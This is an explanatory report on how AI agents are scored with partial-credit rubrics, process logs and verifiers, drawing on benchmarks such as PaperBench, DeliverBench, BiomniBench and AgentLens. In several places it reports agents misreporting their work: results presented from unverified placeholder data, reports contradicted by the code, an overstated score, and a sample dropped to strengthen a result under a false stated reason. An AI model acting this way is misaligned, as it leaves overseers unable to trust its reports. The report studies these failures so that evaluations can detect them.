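| Whole tree | 8,316 | 21.0% | 24.4% | 41.4% |

These are the first scores, from early 2025. The human column covers only three of the papers, and the people had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in the main setup, at 21.0%. In a second setup, which prevented the agent from stopping early, OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% but matched none of the papers' results. Nearly all of its marks came from code that looked right.

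Partial credit made it possible to compare agents with people even though nobody had fully replicated a paper. With pass/fail scoring, everyone would have had zero throughout. Starace and colleagues graded snapshots of the work on four of the papers at several points in time. Agents running o1 were ahead in the early hours and then levelled off, while the people started slowly and were ahead after 24 hours. But the scores can be noisy. Three runs on one paper by an agent using o3-mini scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4%.

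Later scores on the full benchmark are somewhat higher. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026) reported averages of 30.5% and 33.7% for two configurations of the AiScientist agent, about 10 and 11 points above the simpler agents it was compared with. These runs predate models such as GPT-6 Astra and probably understate what agents can do now. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *CLEAR* (November 2026).

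*DeepCode* (2025) reported a much higher score for its agent, 75.9 on a subset of the papers, against 72.4 for the best human attempts. The human figure equals the one for code development leaves in the table above, so the comparison is almost certainly about writing code. PaperBench has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, that grades only those leaves and doesn't run the code. Starace and colleagues found that o1's scores on the variant and on the full benchmark correlated weakly, at 0.48. An agent that beats people on Code-Dev has shown that it can write plausible implementations of a paper's methods, but not that it can reproduce the paper's results, which the people also did badly at.

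The trees range from 69 leaves to 1,963. The benchmark scores each paper separately and then averages the 20 scores (*ReproAgent*, 2026), so a typical leaf in the smallest tree counts about 28 times as much as one in the largest. This seems reasonable, since splitting a paper's requirements more finely doesn't make the paper more important, but it means that the total of 8,316 leaves exaggerates how much evidence is behind a score.

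### Rerunning the work and scoring it by stage

PaperBenchX applies a similar method to other sciences, from antenna design to computational chemistry. For each task, an expert chose a claim from a published paper, reproduced it with the field's own simulation software and wrote a rubric. The rubrics have a median of 38 criteria. The expert's reproduction had to work from a clean start, and two other experts reviewed the task. The team also applied the rubric to successful, partial and invalid workflows to see whether their scores differed.

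Grading starts with what Wu and colleagues call *clean replay*. The evaluator deletes everything the agent generated, resets the environment, restores only the submitted package and runs the agent's script without network access. Only files produced by this rerun count as evidence. If the agent reports that a simulation converged, the rerun has to produce a convergence record. PaperBench also reruns the work, but an agent can earn marks there for code that a grader has only read.

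The score is a weighted sum over the leaves, and a run counts as a full reproduction if its score exceeds 90%. Each leaf belongs to one of three stages. *Modeling* covers the setup and assumptions of the simulation, *Execution* covers whether it ran and converged, and *Validation* covers whether the output supports the paper's claim.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.1%, and fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers. The ten agents averaged 62.7% on Modeling, 61.8% on Execution and 42.9% on Validation. Of the 304 runs that scored at least 80% on both Modeling and Execution, only 53 fully reproduced the paper.

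The stage scores are useful mainly because they show where a run went wrong. In one task, on an edge coupler, a component that brings light onto an optical chip, Astra's simulations all ran. That earned it full marks for Execution, but it got only 41.9% for Validation because the simulated coupling for one polarization of the light was only 0.047. Kimi K3 had the best Modeling score on the task, 83.6%, but then produced "not a number" for the coupling. Someone trying to improve these agents would look for a physics error in Astra's run and a numerical failure in Kimi's.

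### Scoring each handoff and the final delivery

PaperBenchX and PaperBench both grade what the agent leaves at the end. DeliverBench, which also scores the work after each subtask, has 11 projects from fields such as finance, law and medicine, with 6 to 21 subtasks each. For a project with $T$ subtasks, the two scores are

$$\text{Process} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S(D_t, R_t), \qquad \text{Final} = S(D, R^{\text{final}})$$

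where $D_t$ is the work that the agent submitted after subtask $t$, $R_t$ is the rubric for that subtask, $D$ is the final package and $S$ applies a rubric to a set of files. New material and client feedback arrive during the project. The agent keeps working from its own earlier files, and nobody replaces a faulty one with a correct version.

All seven agents scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on the subtasks. Claude Opus 5, the best on both, averaged 79.8 on the subtasks and 65.0 on the final package. The final package scored lower than the subtasks in 69 of the 77 combinations of agent and project.

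Some of the gap comes from corrections that did not reach every file they affected. In a financial review of a manufacturer, the client corrected a planned payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. An agent running GLM 5.2 entered the new figure in its change note but left the old one in the schedule used for the calculations. In an audit project, all seven agents met the four criteria that directly addressed the reviewers' comments, but only four met a criterion on carrying the changes through, and one met a criterion on making them traceable across the files.

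The gap between the subtask and final scores does not measure how much the work deteriorated, because the two rubrics differ. *DeliverBench* reuses only 1,150 of its 3,828 subtask criteria for the final package, and adds 485 others on whether the files agree and whether the client could use the package as a whole. An agent could do equally good work throughout and still get a lower final score because the final criteria are harder. To isolate deterioration, one would have to compare scores on the 1,150 shared criteria.

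### When one mistake costs many marks

PaperBench has an extreme case of the problem DeepFinance warned about, in which one early mistake makes an agent fail many later criteria. An agent that forgets to include the script gets zero on every execution and result match leaf, however good its code is. Those leaves make up 4,642 of the 8,316, or 56%.

The wording of the criteria can have the same effect. In the gene example, Run A got 6 out of 10 because the rubric gave credit for putting the samples on a common scale and testing each gene. If the criteria had instead required the scaled data and test results to match a reference analysis, Run A's score would have fallen to 2, because the bad samples it kept would have made both wrong.

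Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the score. Someone who wants to use the results has good reason to give no credit for statistics computed on contaminated data. But Run A made two mistakes, and a score of 2 would mislead someone comparing agents' skills by suggesting that the agent could barely do anything.

School examiners deal with this by marking later steps as if the earlier result had been right, which they call carrying the error forward. This is harder with agents, because the grader has to work out how to continue correctly from the wrong result. An evaluator can instead give the agent a correct intermediate file before each new subtask. This keeps the subtasks separate, but the evaluator can no longer see whether the agent would have found and repaired its own mistake, as Claude Opus 5 did with the missing workbook.

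A rubric can also record which criteria depend on which. PaperBench's trees put prerequisites before the requirements that need them, but do not specify which earlier leaves a later leaf needs. Starace and colleagues suggest dependency graphs as an improvement. With such a graph, a grader could distinguish leaves that failed independently from those that failed because of an earlier problem. PaperBenchX tests its graders by corrupting one input or result at a time and confirming that only the leaves that depend on it lose marks. A single fault then does not lower the score for unrelated work, though it may still affect many dependent leaves.

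### Easy subtasks and arbitrary weights

Partial credit can also make a run look better than it is. In one PaperBenchX task, the agent must simulate an eight-element smartphone antenna system. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 41.3%, even though both missed the central result, which concerns how well the antennas accept power at the intended frequency. They earned their points by getting the simulations to run and matching secondary measurements.

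In a flat list with equal weights, splitting an easy subtask into ten criteria makes it worth ten times as much. A tree avoids this because a branch's weight stays the same however many leaves it has. One PaperBench tree has 1,815 execution leaves and only 22 result match leaves, so weighting all leaves equally would have made the results almost irrelevant to the score. Whoever writes the tree can still give an easy branch too much weight.

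The weights seldom have an objective basis. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would have been just as valid. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of tree to grade the trajectories of an agent that breaks into a practice computer network. The rubric's writer chooses the weights, which default to 1. The leaves cover what the agent achieved, how discreetly it worked and how thorough it was. One leaf checks whether the agent stayed away from a particular sensitive machine.

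A weighted average lets good marks elsewhere offset breaking an essential rule. Raising the rule's weight only partly solves this, and some rubrics instead use a *gate*, a criterion whose failure fails the whole run.

Different weights can change which agent ranks first, as they did with Runs A and B. The same could happen in PaperBenchX, where GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 overall, 55.1% to 52.5%, and on Modeling and Execution. If only Validation counted, Opus 5 would lead, 47.8% to 45.3%. Evaluators should at least publish the scores for each branch or stage so that readers can apply their own weights. Recomputing the ranking under a few other plausible sets of weights is also useful. If two agents swap places, the benchmark has not established which is better overall.

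### Subtask lists that give away the solution

Giving an agent the list of subtasks also gives it a plan. If the gene task came with its six subtasks written out, the agent would be much less likely to skip removing bad samples or correcting for thousands of tests. The benchmark would then measure how well the agent carries out an expert's plan, but would hardly test the harder skill of knowing what a sound analysis needs.

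PaperBench and PaperBenchX therefore hide their rubrics from the agent, but the agent still gets some guidance. For a task about an optical grating, PaperBenchX tells the agent which five versions of the grating to simulate and what records to keep, including records that show whether a finer simulation gives the same answer. DeliverBench gives more guidance because experts have already divided each project into subtasks with their own instructions, so its scores measure how well agents carry out a plan made by experts.

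Hiding the rubric creates the opposite risk, that an agent loses marks for omitting something it wasn't asked for. SWE-bench's hidden tests had this fault. DeliverBench has experts compare the instructions with the rubric to catch such cases, and PaperBench includes clarifications from the papers' authors for the same reason.

A subtask list may also describe only one of several valid ways to do the task. An agent that finds a bad sample during the statistical test might fail a criterion for cleaning the data first. PaperBenchX had experts list the acceptable alternatives when they defined each task, which helps as long as they anticipated every method that agents use. A rubric that divides the work more finely contains more assumptions about how the work will be done.

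### Counting steps when no run succeeds

AI companies also use partial credit in tests for dangerous capabilities. Starace and colleagues proposed using PaperBench as a measure in the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because an agent that can replicate AI research might also speed up the development of more powerful AI. In December 2025, OpenAI listed PaperBench among the tests of AI self-improvement in its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.2.

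Testers in this position want a warning before the agent succeeds. In the 20-step example, raising the success rate per step from 0.50 to 0.80 raises the rate of full success from about one in a million to 1.2%. Raising the per-step rate again to 0.95 brings full success to 36%. Someone who counted only full successes would barely notice the first improvement and could be surprised by the second. The number of completed steps would rise with both improvements, from 10 to 16 to 19.

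A low success rate may not be reassuring, because attackers can try more than once. An agent that succeeds 1.2% of the time has about a 70% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. A person might also help the agent past the one step it cannot do. Both are reasons to care about near misses that an ordinary benchmark could ignore.

A count of completed steps can mislead if the steps differ a lot in difficulty. An agent that completes 18 of 20 steps may be one small improvement away from success, or it may have done all the easy steps and be stuck on the two hard ones. In PaperBench, result match scores were close to zero while overall scores passed 20%, so the overall score alone would have made the agents look closer to replicating a paper than they were. Testers can tell whether an agent is close to success or stuck by recording how often each step succeeds, and by starting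 some runs just before the hardest step to see whether the agent ever gets past it.

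## Grading the agent's decisions

A subtask's result doesn't always show whether the agent made a good decision. In the gene example, the second subtask is to remove bad samples, and someone grading the output would check whether the contaminated sample is gone. Suppose one agent removes that sample because the difference between the treated and untreated groups looks bigger without it. The cleaned data are correct, but an agent that drops samples for this reason will sooner or later drop good ones. A second agent runs the standard quality measures on every sample, finds nothing unusual and keeps them all. This contamination doesn't affect any of those measures, so the agent had no way to know that its cleaned data are wrong.

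A grader asks whether the information the agent had at that point justified its choice of method, comparison, assumption or check. By that standard, the first agent fails and the second passes. Applying this standard takes some discipline because graders usually have information that the agent lacked, such as the right answer.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built around decisions that real laboratories had made in drug discovery and genomics. The agent gets only the records that existed when the laboratory had to choose its next experiment, and must commit to a next step. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, satisfied about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

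*EpiBench* (2026), which grades final answers about the chemical marks and packaging of DNA, has similar results. The strongest agent passed 45.0% of its attempts. Agents often found the relevant files or computed useful intermediate values, but then fell back on a familiar default method or a related statistic that the data did not support. Partial credit for subtasks would reward the intermediate values, but a grader would have to examine the choice that followed to find the error.

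### Writing a criterion for a decision

An agent makes hundreds of small choices on a long task, and most of them don't matter. Rubric writers therefore look for *chokepoints*, the decisions that every sound route through the task has to get right. *scBench-Long* (2026), a single-cell biology benchmark, uses rubrics of this kind. One of its chokepoints is keeping track of which cells came from which donor. Any sound analysis has to do this, whatever software it uses, because a thousand cells from one person are not evidence about a thousand people.

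The fifth subtask of the gene example, correcting for running thousands of tests, shows how to write such a criterion. Every sound analysis accounts for the 20,000 genes examined before claiming that any gene changed, so the criterion should require the agent to do this. "The agent used the Benjamini–Hochberg method" would be too narrow, because that is only one way to make the correction.

The author then lists acceptable ways to do this. Each gene's test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. The Bonferroni method divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, so a gene counts only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the genes it flags. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

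$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{20{,}000} \times 0.05$$

and flags the first $k$ genes. A third method shuffles the treated and untreated labels many times and records the largest difference among all genes each time, which shows how large a difference chance alone produces.

These methods can give different results. If the smallest p-value is 0.00001 and the tenth smallest is 0.000024, Bonferroni flags no genes, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags at least ten, because its threshold at rank 10 is 0.000025. A grader who compared the agent's list with a reference list would fail one of two sound analyses.

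The list should also cover tempting mistakes. An agent might pick the 50 genes with the smallest p-values and correct for only 50 tests. This is invalid because it chose those genes by looking at all 20,000 results. An agent that first discards genes with almost no activity in any sample, without looking at the labels, can validly correct for only the remaining genes.

Next, the author specifies what evidence in the trajectory would show the agent's choice. Many gene-analysis packages print adjusted p-values beside the raw ones by default, so a column of adjusted values doesn't prove that the agent made a choice. The grader needs to see which column the agent relied on when it claimed that the gene changed. It is easy to write criteria that can't be judged from the available evidence. For *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of microscope-image analysis, a cell biologist reviewed 20 runs item by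 item and skipped 188 of the 1,273 rubric items because they did not apply or could not be judged from the files.

Finally, the author fixes the levels of credit. The fifth subtask is worth two points, which could work as follows.

| Points | What the grader finds |
|---|---|
| 2 | The code or results show an accepted correction for all the genes tested, and the agent's claim relies on the corrected values |
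| 1 | The agent corrected only for a shortlist chosen by p-value, or computed corrected values and then relied on the raw ones |
| 0 | The agent made no correction, or there is only a sentence in the report that mentions one |

Run A gets 0 and Run B gets 2. An agent that used the shuffling method would also get 2, even if it flagged different genes than the author's analysis did. Two yes-or-no criteria worth a point each would work nearly as well and leave graders less to interpret.

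### BiomniBench

*BiomniBench*, which Qu and colleagues released in May 2026, applies rubrics to whole trajectories in biomedical research. Its first release has 100 data-analysis tasks of 17 types. The team developed each task from a published paper with the help of one of the paper's authors or another expert in the field.

Qu and colleagues give two arguments against grading only the final answer. First, a correct answer can come from memory, from gaming the check or from wrong reasoning that happens to produce the right number. Second, a valid alternative analysis fails if its answer differs from the reference. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), a post that introduced an early version of the benchmark, illustrates the second argument with an agent that loads the right data, filters it properly and chooses a reasonable statistical method that the reference did not use. That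 agent scores zero, the same as an agent that failed at every step.

The second argument is weaker where better questions would solve the problem. Phylo, which offers an agent called Biomni Lab, examined BixBench, an earlier answer-graded benchmark, and found wrong reference answers and questions that left out necessary details. Biomni Lab scored 52.2% on the full benchmark and 88.7% on a set of 50 questions that Phylo had checked and partly rewritten. The two sets differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but many of the failures evidently came from the questions. The argument still applies where a question has several defensible answers however carefully it is worded.

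Phylo's *Running a benchmark* gives the rubric for one task. The agent gets genetic data on breast tumours and must find out whether mutations in the gene ESR1 and changes in a group of genes called the MAPK pathway tend to occur in the same tumours or in different ones. The question covers only tumours of one subtype that had already received hormone therapy. Six criteria add up to 100 points, and each has three fixed levels. For the choice of tumours, the agent gets 15 points if it restricts the analysis to the right group and explains why, 7 if it has the right subtype but mixes primary and metastatic samples, and 0 otherwise. A seventh criterion deducts 5 points if some claims lack a clear source and 10 if values are untraceable or fabricated.

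Some of these criteria check answers as well as decisions. To earn the full 10 points for interpretation, an agent must conclude that the two kinds of change are largely mutually exclusive, and a wrong conclusion earns no points. An agent that reached a different result because of a defensible earlier choice would lose points here too, so the second argument against outcome checks also partly applies to this rubric.

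Qu and colleagues found that agents reliably tied their claims to real sources but consistently fell short in choosing methods, interpreting the biology and reasoning scientifically. Leading commercial and open-weight models scored within a few points of each other. Changing the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, affected scores more than moving to the next generation of models. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Biomni*, the best published score was 73.3 out of 100, for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, though newer models may well do better. The weakness in choosing methods is more credible because EpiBench, which grades answers, found much the same thing.

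### Judgment in financial analysis

One DeepFinance task shows the benefit of labeling output, workflow and judgment criteria separately. A buyer is considering a company whose owner wants an extra $3 million if two new parts go into production. The buyer's pricing rules count future earnings from the parts only if there is at least an 80% chance that both reach production. Both parts depend on a single approval, which has a 95% chance, and each must then pass its own trial, which has a 90% chance. The correct probability is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%, so the earnings don't count.

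An analyst who mistakenly counted the shared approval once for each part would get 73% and would also leave the earnings out. A criterion that checked only the decision would miss this error. The rubric catches it with a workflow criterion that requires counting the approval once, just as a check on the fifth subtask catches Run A.

The best of 22 configurations, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 57.6% of the criteria. Hahn and colleagues found that agents often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, agents did the borrowing-limit calculation correctly but used the wrong earnings subtotal. In another task, they applied all the royalty rules to a forecast that left out a sales channel.

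Agents also found important evidence but did not use it. In the acquisition task, the buyer may choose the closing date, and a date in April would change the payouts to shareholders and lower the required offer by about $1.25 million. Every attempt by the leading models missed this saving, although several had noted the buyer's right to choose the date. A criterion such as "the agent found the clause on the closing date" would have passed those runs, so the criterion has to cover what the agent did with the clause.

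These findings come from Hahn and colleagues' reading of runs, because their results table combines the three labels into one percentage. The published judgment criteria also concern the finished workbook, for example whether it recommends paying all in cash. A grader can therefore decide them easily, without relying on the agent's account of its reasons. But an agent could satisfy such a criterion by guessing the recommendation, so the criterion works best alongside a workflow criterion on the same decision.

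### Storing logs and checking them

Almost every benchmark saves the agent's trajectory, but few use it in the score. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of benchmarks for automated research, distinguishes five levels of claim that an evaluation can support. The second is that the agent did the task correctly under stated checks. The third is that it worked competently, and for this the survey requires process evidence that someone has checked against criteria, "beyond stored logs". A benchmark that saves every command but scores only the answer therefore supports claims only up to the second level.

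Most of the representative benchmarks in the survey are at the second level, and only three are at the third. The survey is selective, so this isn't a count of the whole field. The three show what checking can find:

- **BLADE** has 12 research questions with data, for which 11 experts built up a set of 536 defensible decisions about variables, transformations and statistical models. GPT-4o produced an analysis that ran in 96% of cases, but its analyses covered less than 13% of the experts' choices of variables and models. Low coverage doesn't prove that any single choice was bad, since an agent could make the same good choice every time.
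- **AstaBench**'s end-to-end tasks require a report, code and other files. A step passes only if at least one of these supports it and none contradicts it. In 16% of the assessments, the report made a criterion look satisfied but the code or files contradicted it.
- **MLR-Bench** has graders look at execution records as well as papers. In eight of ten tasks, the agent Claude Code reported results from synthetic or placeholder data that nobody had verified.

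A grader who read only the reports would have accepted much of this work. An agent's stated reasons can mislead a grader in the same way, because the agent writes them too and they may not show why it acted. It can leave out what drove a choice, or give a respectable reason for a choice it had already made. For example, the agent that removed a sample to strengthen its result could write "removed sample 7 for low quality".

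The agent's logged actions are safer evidence than its explanation. If the agent computed quality measures for every sample, applied one cut-off to all of them and only then compared the groups, its stated reason is plausible. If it first ran the comparison with sample 7, then without it, and never computed a quality measure, the stated reason is false. A criterion can require the right order of actions without relying on the explanation.

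Requiring a written explanation is reasonable when readers will need one, but a grader should treat it as part of the agent's report. In Phylo's recipe for the breast tumour task, the model judge sees only two files written by the agent, its answer and an account of its analysis. The account must include the code and intermediate results, which makes an analysis harder to invent. But the judge has no log to compare them with, so it can't confirm that the code ran or that it produced those results.

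### Microsoft's Universal Verifier

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a grader for agents that use websites, for instance to find a product and put it in a shopping cart. Their Universal Verifier, which a team at Microsoft Research built with the company Browserbase, uses language models to write a rubric for each task and apply it to the agent's actions and screenshots. It produces two separate results. The outcome label is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

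$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points available}_i}$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of criteria that apply to the run. Some criteria are conditional, and whether they apply becomes clear only after the agent has attempted the task. In one task, the agent must report the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on certain dates, or report that there are none. It earned 2 of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the price, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. If no such flights had existed, the last criterion would have dropped out of both sums, and the same work would have scored 9/9.

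The two results differ mainly when something outside the agent's control prevents success. An agent that finds the right product but has no password for the login page fails on outcome, but gets full process credit if it reports the obstacle clearly. Agents also lose no process points for sold-out items, closed businesses or CAPTCHAs. They do lose points for choosing the wrong product, giving up after one failed attempt, skipping a required step or claiming something without evidence. When the team applied the verifier to a GPT-5 agent's runs on the WebTailBench benchmark, 63.5% succeeded on process and 39.9% on outcome.

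The rubrics caused many of the early errors. Models that write rubrics tend to invent requirements, which Rosset and colleagues call *phantom criteria*. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had asked for. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under a rubric without the invented criteria, and with the rest slightly rearranged, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

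The team also had to separate writing the rubric from applying it. When a single step did both, the model wrote lenient criteria that it could see the agent had met. The verifier now writes the rubric from the task alone, then judges each criterion by whether the agent's actions were reasonable given the information the agent had at that step, so the agent doesn't lose marks repeatedly for one mistake. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics.

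A rubric written in advance can't list everything that might go wrong, so the verifier searches each trajectory separately for harmful side effects. For example, an agent comparing delivery times for a coolant sensor also put the sensor in the shopping cart. The verifier scores each criterion twice, once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, and the screenshots take precedence if the two conflict. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened showed 2.8%.

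To measure how well the verifier agreed with people, the team had at least two annotators label each of 106 runs. Annotators judged a run before seeing the verifier's verdict, then could change their judgment after seeing it. They judged process both as a yes or no and as a rubric score, and the team counted scores of 0.8 or higher as successes.

| Cohen's kappa | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
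| Two annotators, before seeing the verdict | 0.57 | 0.45 (yes or no), 0.36 (rubric score) |
| Verifier and annotators, before seeing it | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Verifier and annotators, after seeing it | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Annotators agreed less on process than on outcome, whether measured by kappa or by raw agreement, which was 79.6% for outcome and 72.8% for the yes-or-no process label. Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging process is inherently more subjective. Showing annotators the verifier's reasoning left their agreement on process unchanged at 72.8%.

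Rosset and colleagues say that the verifier agrees with human annotators about as often as they agree with each other. This was true of process judgments even before annotators saw the verifier's verdict, but of outcome judgments only afterward. Of the 34 outcome judgments that annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure, after the verifier identified a fault they had missed. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 because the agent set all the right filters, and then noticed a cheaper car in the results. Changes like this look like real corrections, but some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, and the study's design gives no way to tell which did.

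On a second set of 140 runs, labelled by Microsoft's own experts, kappa was 0.64 for outcome and 0.59 for process. The verifier accepted only 1% of the runs the experts had called failures, but it rejected 32% of those they had called successes. Anyone using it to estimate a success rate would need to correct for this imbalance.

### Sound routes that nobody foresaw

The main objection to decision rubrics is that they penalise good work that their authors didn't think of. Suppose the second criterion in the gene example is "the agent removed the bad samples". An agent might instead keep every sample and give the poor ones less weight in the test, as a statistician might. This is often a better use of the data, but the agent would fail the criterion. The harm is greater if people then train or select agents on such scores, because this favours agents that follow the rubric author's habits.

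Published rubrics give the objection some support. The rubric for the breast tumour task requires a one-sided Fisher's exact test for full marks on statistical testing. This test gives the chance of seeing so little overlap if the two kinds of change were unrelated. A shuffling test could answer the same question, but the rubric doesn't mention it, so the grader would have to decide whether it counts as "an inappropriate test". In LabBench, the criteria come from what the laboratory decided, but other choices may also have been good. The best agents failed 59% of the criteria, and some of those failures may reflect a reasonable difference of opinion.

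In Phylo's early results on 15 tasks, senior scientists from large pharmaceutical companies averaged 68.5 out of 100 and junior scientists averaged 48.5. The 20-point gap suggests that the rubrics measure expertise. But the senior scientists lost almost a third of the marks, and the average doesn't show how many they lost for mistakes, for brief write-ups or for sound choices that the rubric didn't allow.

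Defenders of process rubrics can answer that outcome checks have the same problem, though it is harder to see. *BixBench3* (2026) grades computational biology by comparing the agent's output files with published ones. A valid alternative method could produce files that don't match, so each task has to prescribe the method. This prevents unfair failures, but it also takes the decision away from the agent. *BixBench3* acknowledges that the benchmark therefore tests whether agents can execute analyses but not whether they can decide which are worth doing.

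Better criteria can also avoid much of the damage. The criterion "The agent kept bad samples from distorting the comparison" accepts both removing the samples and giving them lower weights. BLADE collected alternative approaches from 11 experts, who together will think of more than one expert would. DeepFinance has a field for a "justifiable alternative", although the alternative in its published sample only allows a price to differ in the third decimal place. The Universal Verifier accepts a run in which the agent met an obstacle on one website and got the correct result from another.

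Broader criteria are harder to grade because they rely more on the grader's judgment. If a criterion accepts any appropriate test instead of naming one, the grader must know which tests are appropriate. Even graders who know this may disagree, and the Browserbase annotators already agreed less about process than about outcomes. A rubric author can limit disagreement by listing the known alternatives and adding a rule for the rest, such as having a second expert review any method not on the list. If the expert accepts the method, the evaluator adds it to the list and regrades earlier runs that used it.

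Rubric authors can measure the problem before they publish. They could ask experts who didn't help write the rubric to do the task, have others confirm that the work is sound, and then grade it with the rubric. Any marks the work loses are due to faults in the rubric. PaperBenchX did something close to this when it applied its rubrics to workflows already known to be successful.

Another response is to keep decision scores out of the ranking. *scBench-Long* and *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) rank agents on final answers and use chokepoint rubrics only to find where runs go wrong. If an agent takes a route the rubric's writers didn't foresee, the diagnosis will be mistaken, but someone reading the trajectory can correct it, and the agent's rank doesn't drop.

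The objection is weakest for chokepoints such as correcting for thousands of tests, where experts know the acceptable methods and can say why the others fail. It is strongest for open choices such as picking the next experiment, and it will grow stronger as agents come to know more than the people who write the rubrics. The errors in TheoPhysEval's answer key were discovered because an agent's numbers didn't match it. But when an agent loses two points for an unfamiliar method, the deduction looks like one for an ordinary mistake, so nobody has an obvious reason to check it.

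## What process grading finds in runs that pass and runs that fail

Evaluators can also collect acceptable routes through a task from passing runs instead of asking experts to list them. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) did this for software repair in *AGENTLENS*. They then looked for what they call *Lucky Passes*, which are runs like Run A in the gene example, where a poor process happened to end in a correct result.

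### How AgentLens scores a run

The team, mostly at Microsoft, collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all in the same harness. The method requires at least five passing runs per task, which left 47 tasks with 1,136 passing and 679 failing runs.

A program first gives every action one of four labels. *Exploration* is reading or searching the code, *implementation* is editing it, *verification* is testing or checking an edit, and *orchestration* is bookkeeping such as writing down a plan. The label depends on the agent's earlier actions, so opening a file normally counts as exploration but counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file. To check the program's labels, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions. They agreed closely (0.93 on a version of kappa for more than two graders), and the program's labels matched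 their consensus 93.8% of the time.

The program then merges five passing runs of a task into one graph. Equivalent actions, such as searching for the same text with two different tools, become a single node, and the graph branches where the runs differ. Each path through the graph is a sequence of actions that led to a pass. The program never scores a run against a graph that includes that run.

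Four signals describe how a run compares with the graph and how orderly it was.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Whether the run takes the graph's actions in roughly the same order | 0.20 |
| Set coverage | The share of the graph's actions that the run takes, in any order | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Whether the run moves forward from one phase to the next, without backtracking or blind retries | 0.30 |
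| Temporal profile | Whether the mix of labels in the early, middle and late thirds of the run resembles the graph's | 0.35 |

Coherence is the only one that doesn't use the graph. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{F}{F+B}\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)$$

where $F$ is the number of forward moves between phases, $B$ the number of backtracks, $r$ the number of blind retries and $n$ the number of transitions from one action to the next. A run with 12 transitions, of which six go forward and two go back, and with four blind retries, scores 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50.

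The team chose the weights that best distinguished passing from failing runs in a separate set of 278. On the main set, a passing run outscores a failing one about 77% of the time, so the score is related to success but is far from a perfect predictor of it.

Sahoo and colleagues used a second score with different weights to sort the passing runs into tiers. A run can get up to 25 points for covering the closest path in the graph, 25 for coherence, 18 for matching at least one action in each phase, 12 for going through the phases in a similar order, 10 for structural alignment and 10 for passing the tests. A passing run with 70 or more points is "Ideal", one with fewer than 47 is "Lucky", and anything between is "Solid". Of the passing runs, 20.2% were Ideal, 69.1% were Solid and 10.7%, or 122 runs, were Lucky.

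| Model | Runs that passed | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passing runs | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
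| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

### How well the Lucky Pass finding holds up

The 10.7% share of passes labeled Lucky depends on a cutoff of 47, and the reason for choosing that cutoff is weak. On the 278 earlier runs, a cutoff of 46.4 on the first score best separated passes from failures. The team rounded it up and applied it to the second score, which has different components. Nobody read runs on either side of the cutoff to check whether those below it were really worse. The share also depends on which runs go into the graphs. It was 8.3% when the team rebuilt them without runs from the model being scored.

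A bigger problem is that 65 of the 100 points reward resemblance to other passing runs. A perfectly orderly run that resembled none of them would score 35, with 25 points for coherence and 10 for passing, and would be labeled Lucky. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes were valid alternative approaches. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in a documentation tool, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored 37 because it had taken only 11% of the reference actions. Excluding the 15 runs lowers the Lucky Pass rate to 9.4%. Using passing runs as the reference has reduced the problem of unforeseen methods but not removed it.

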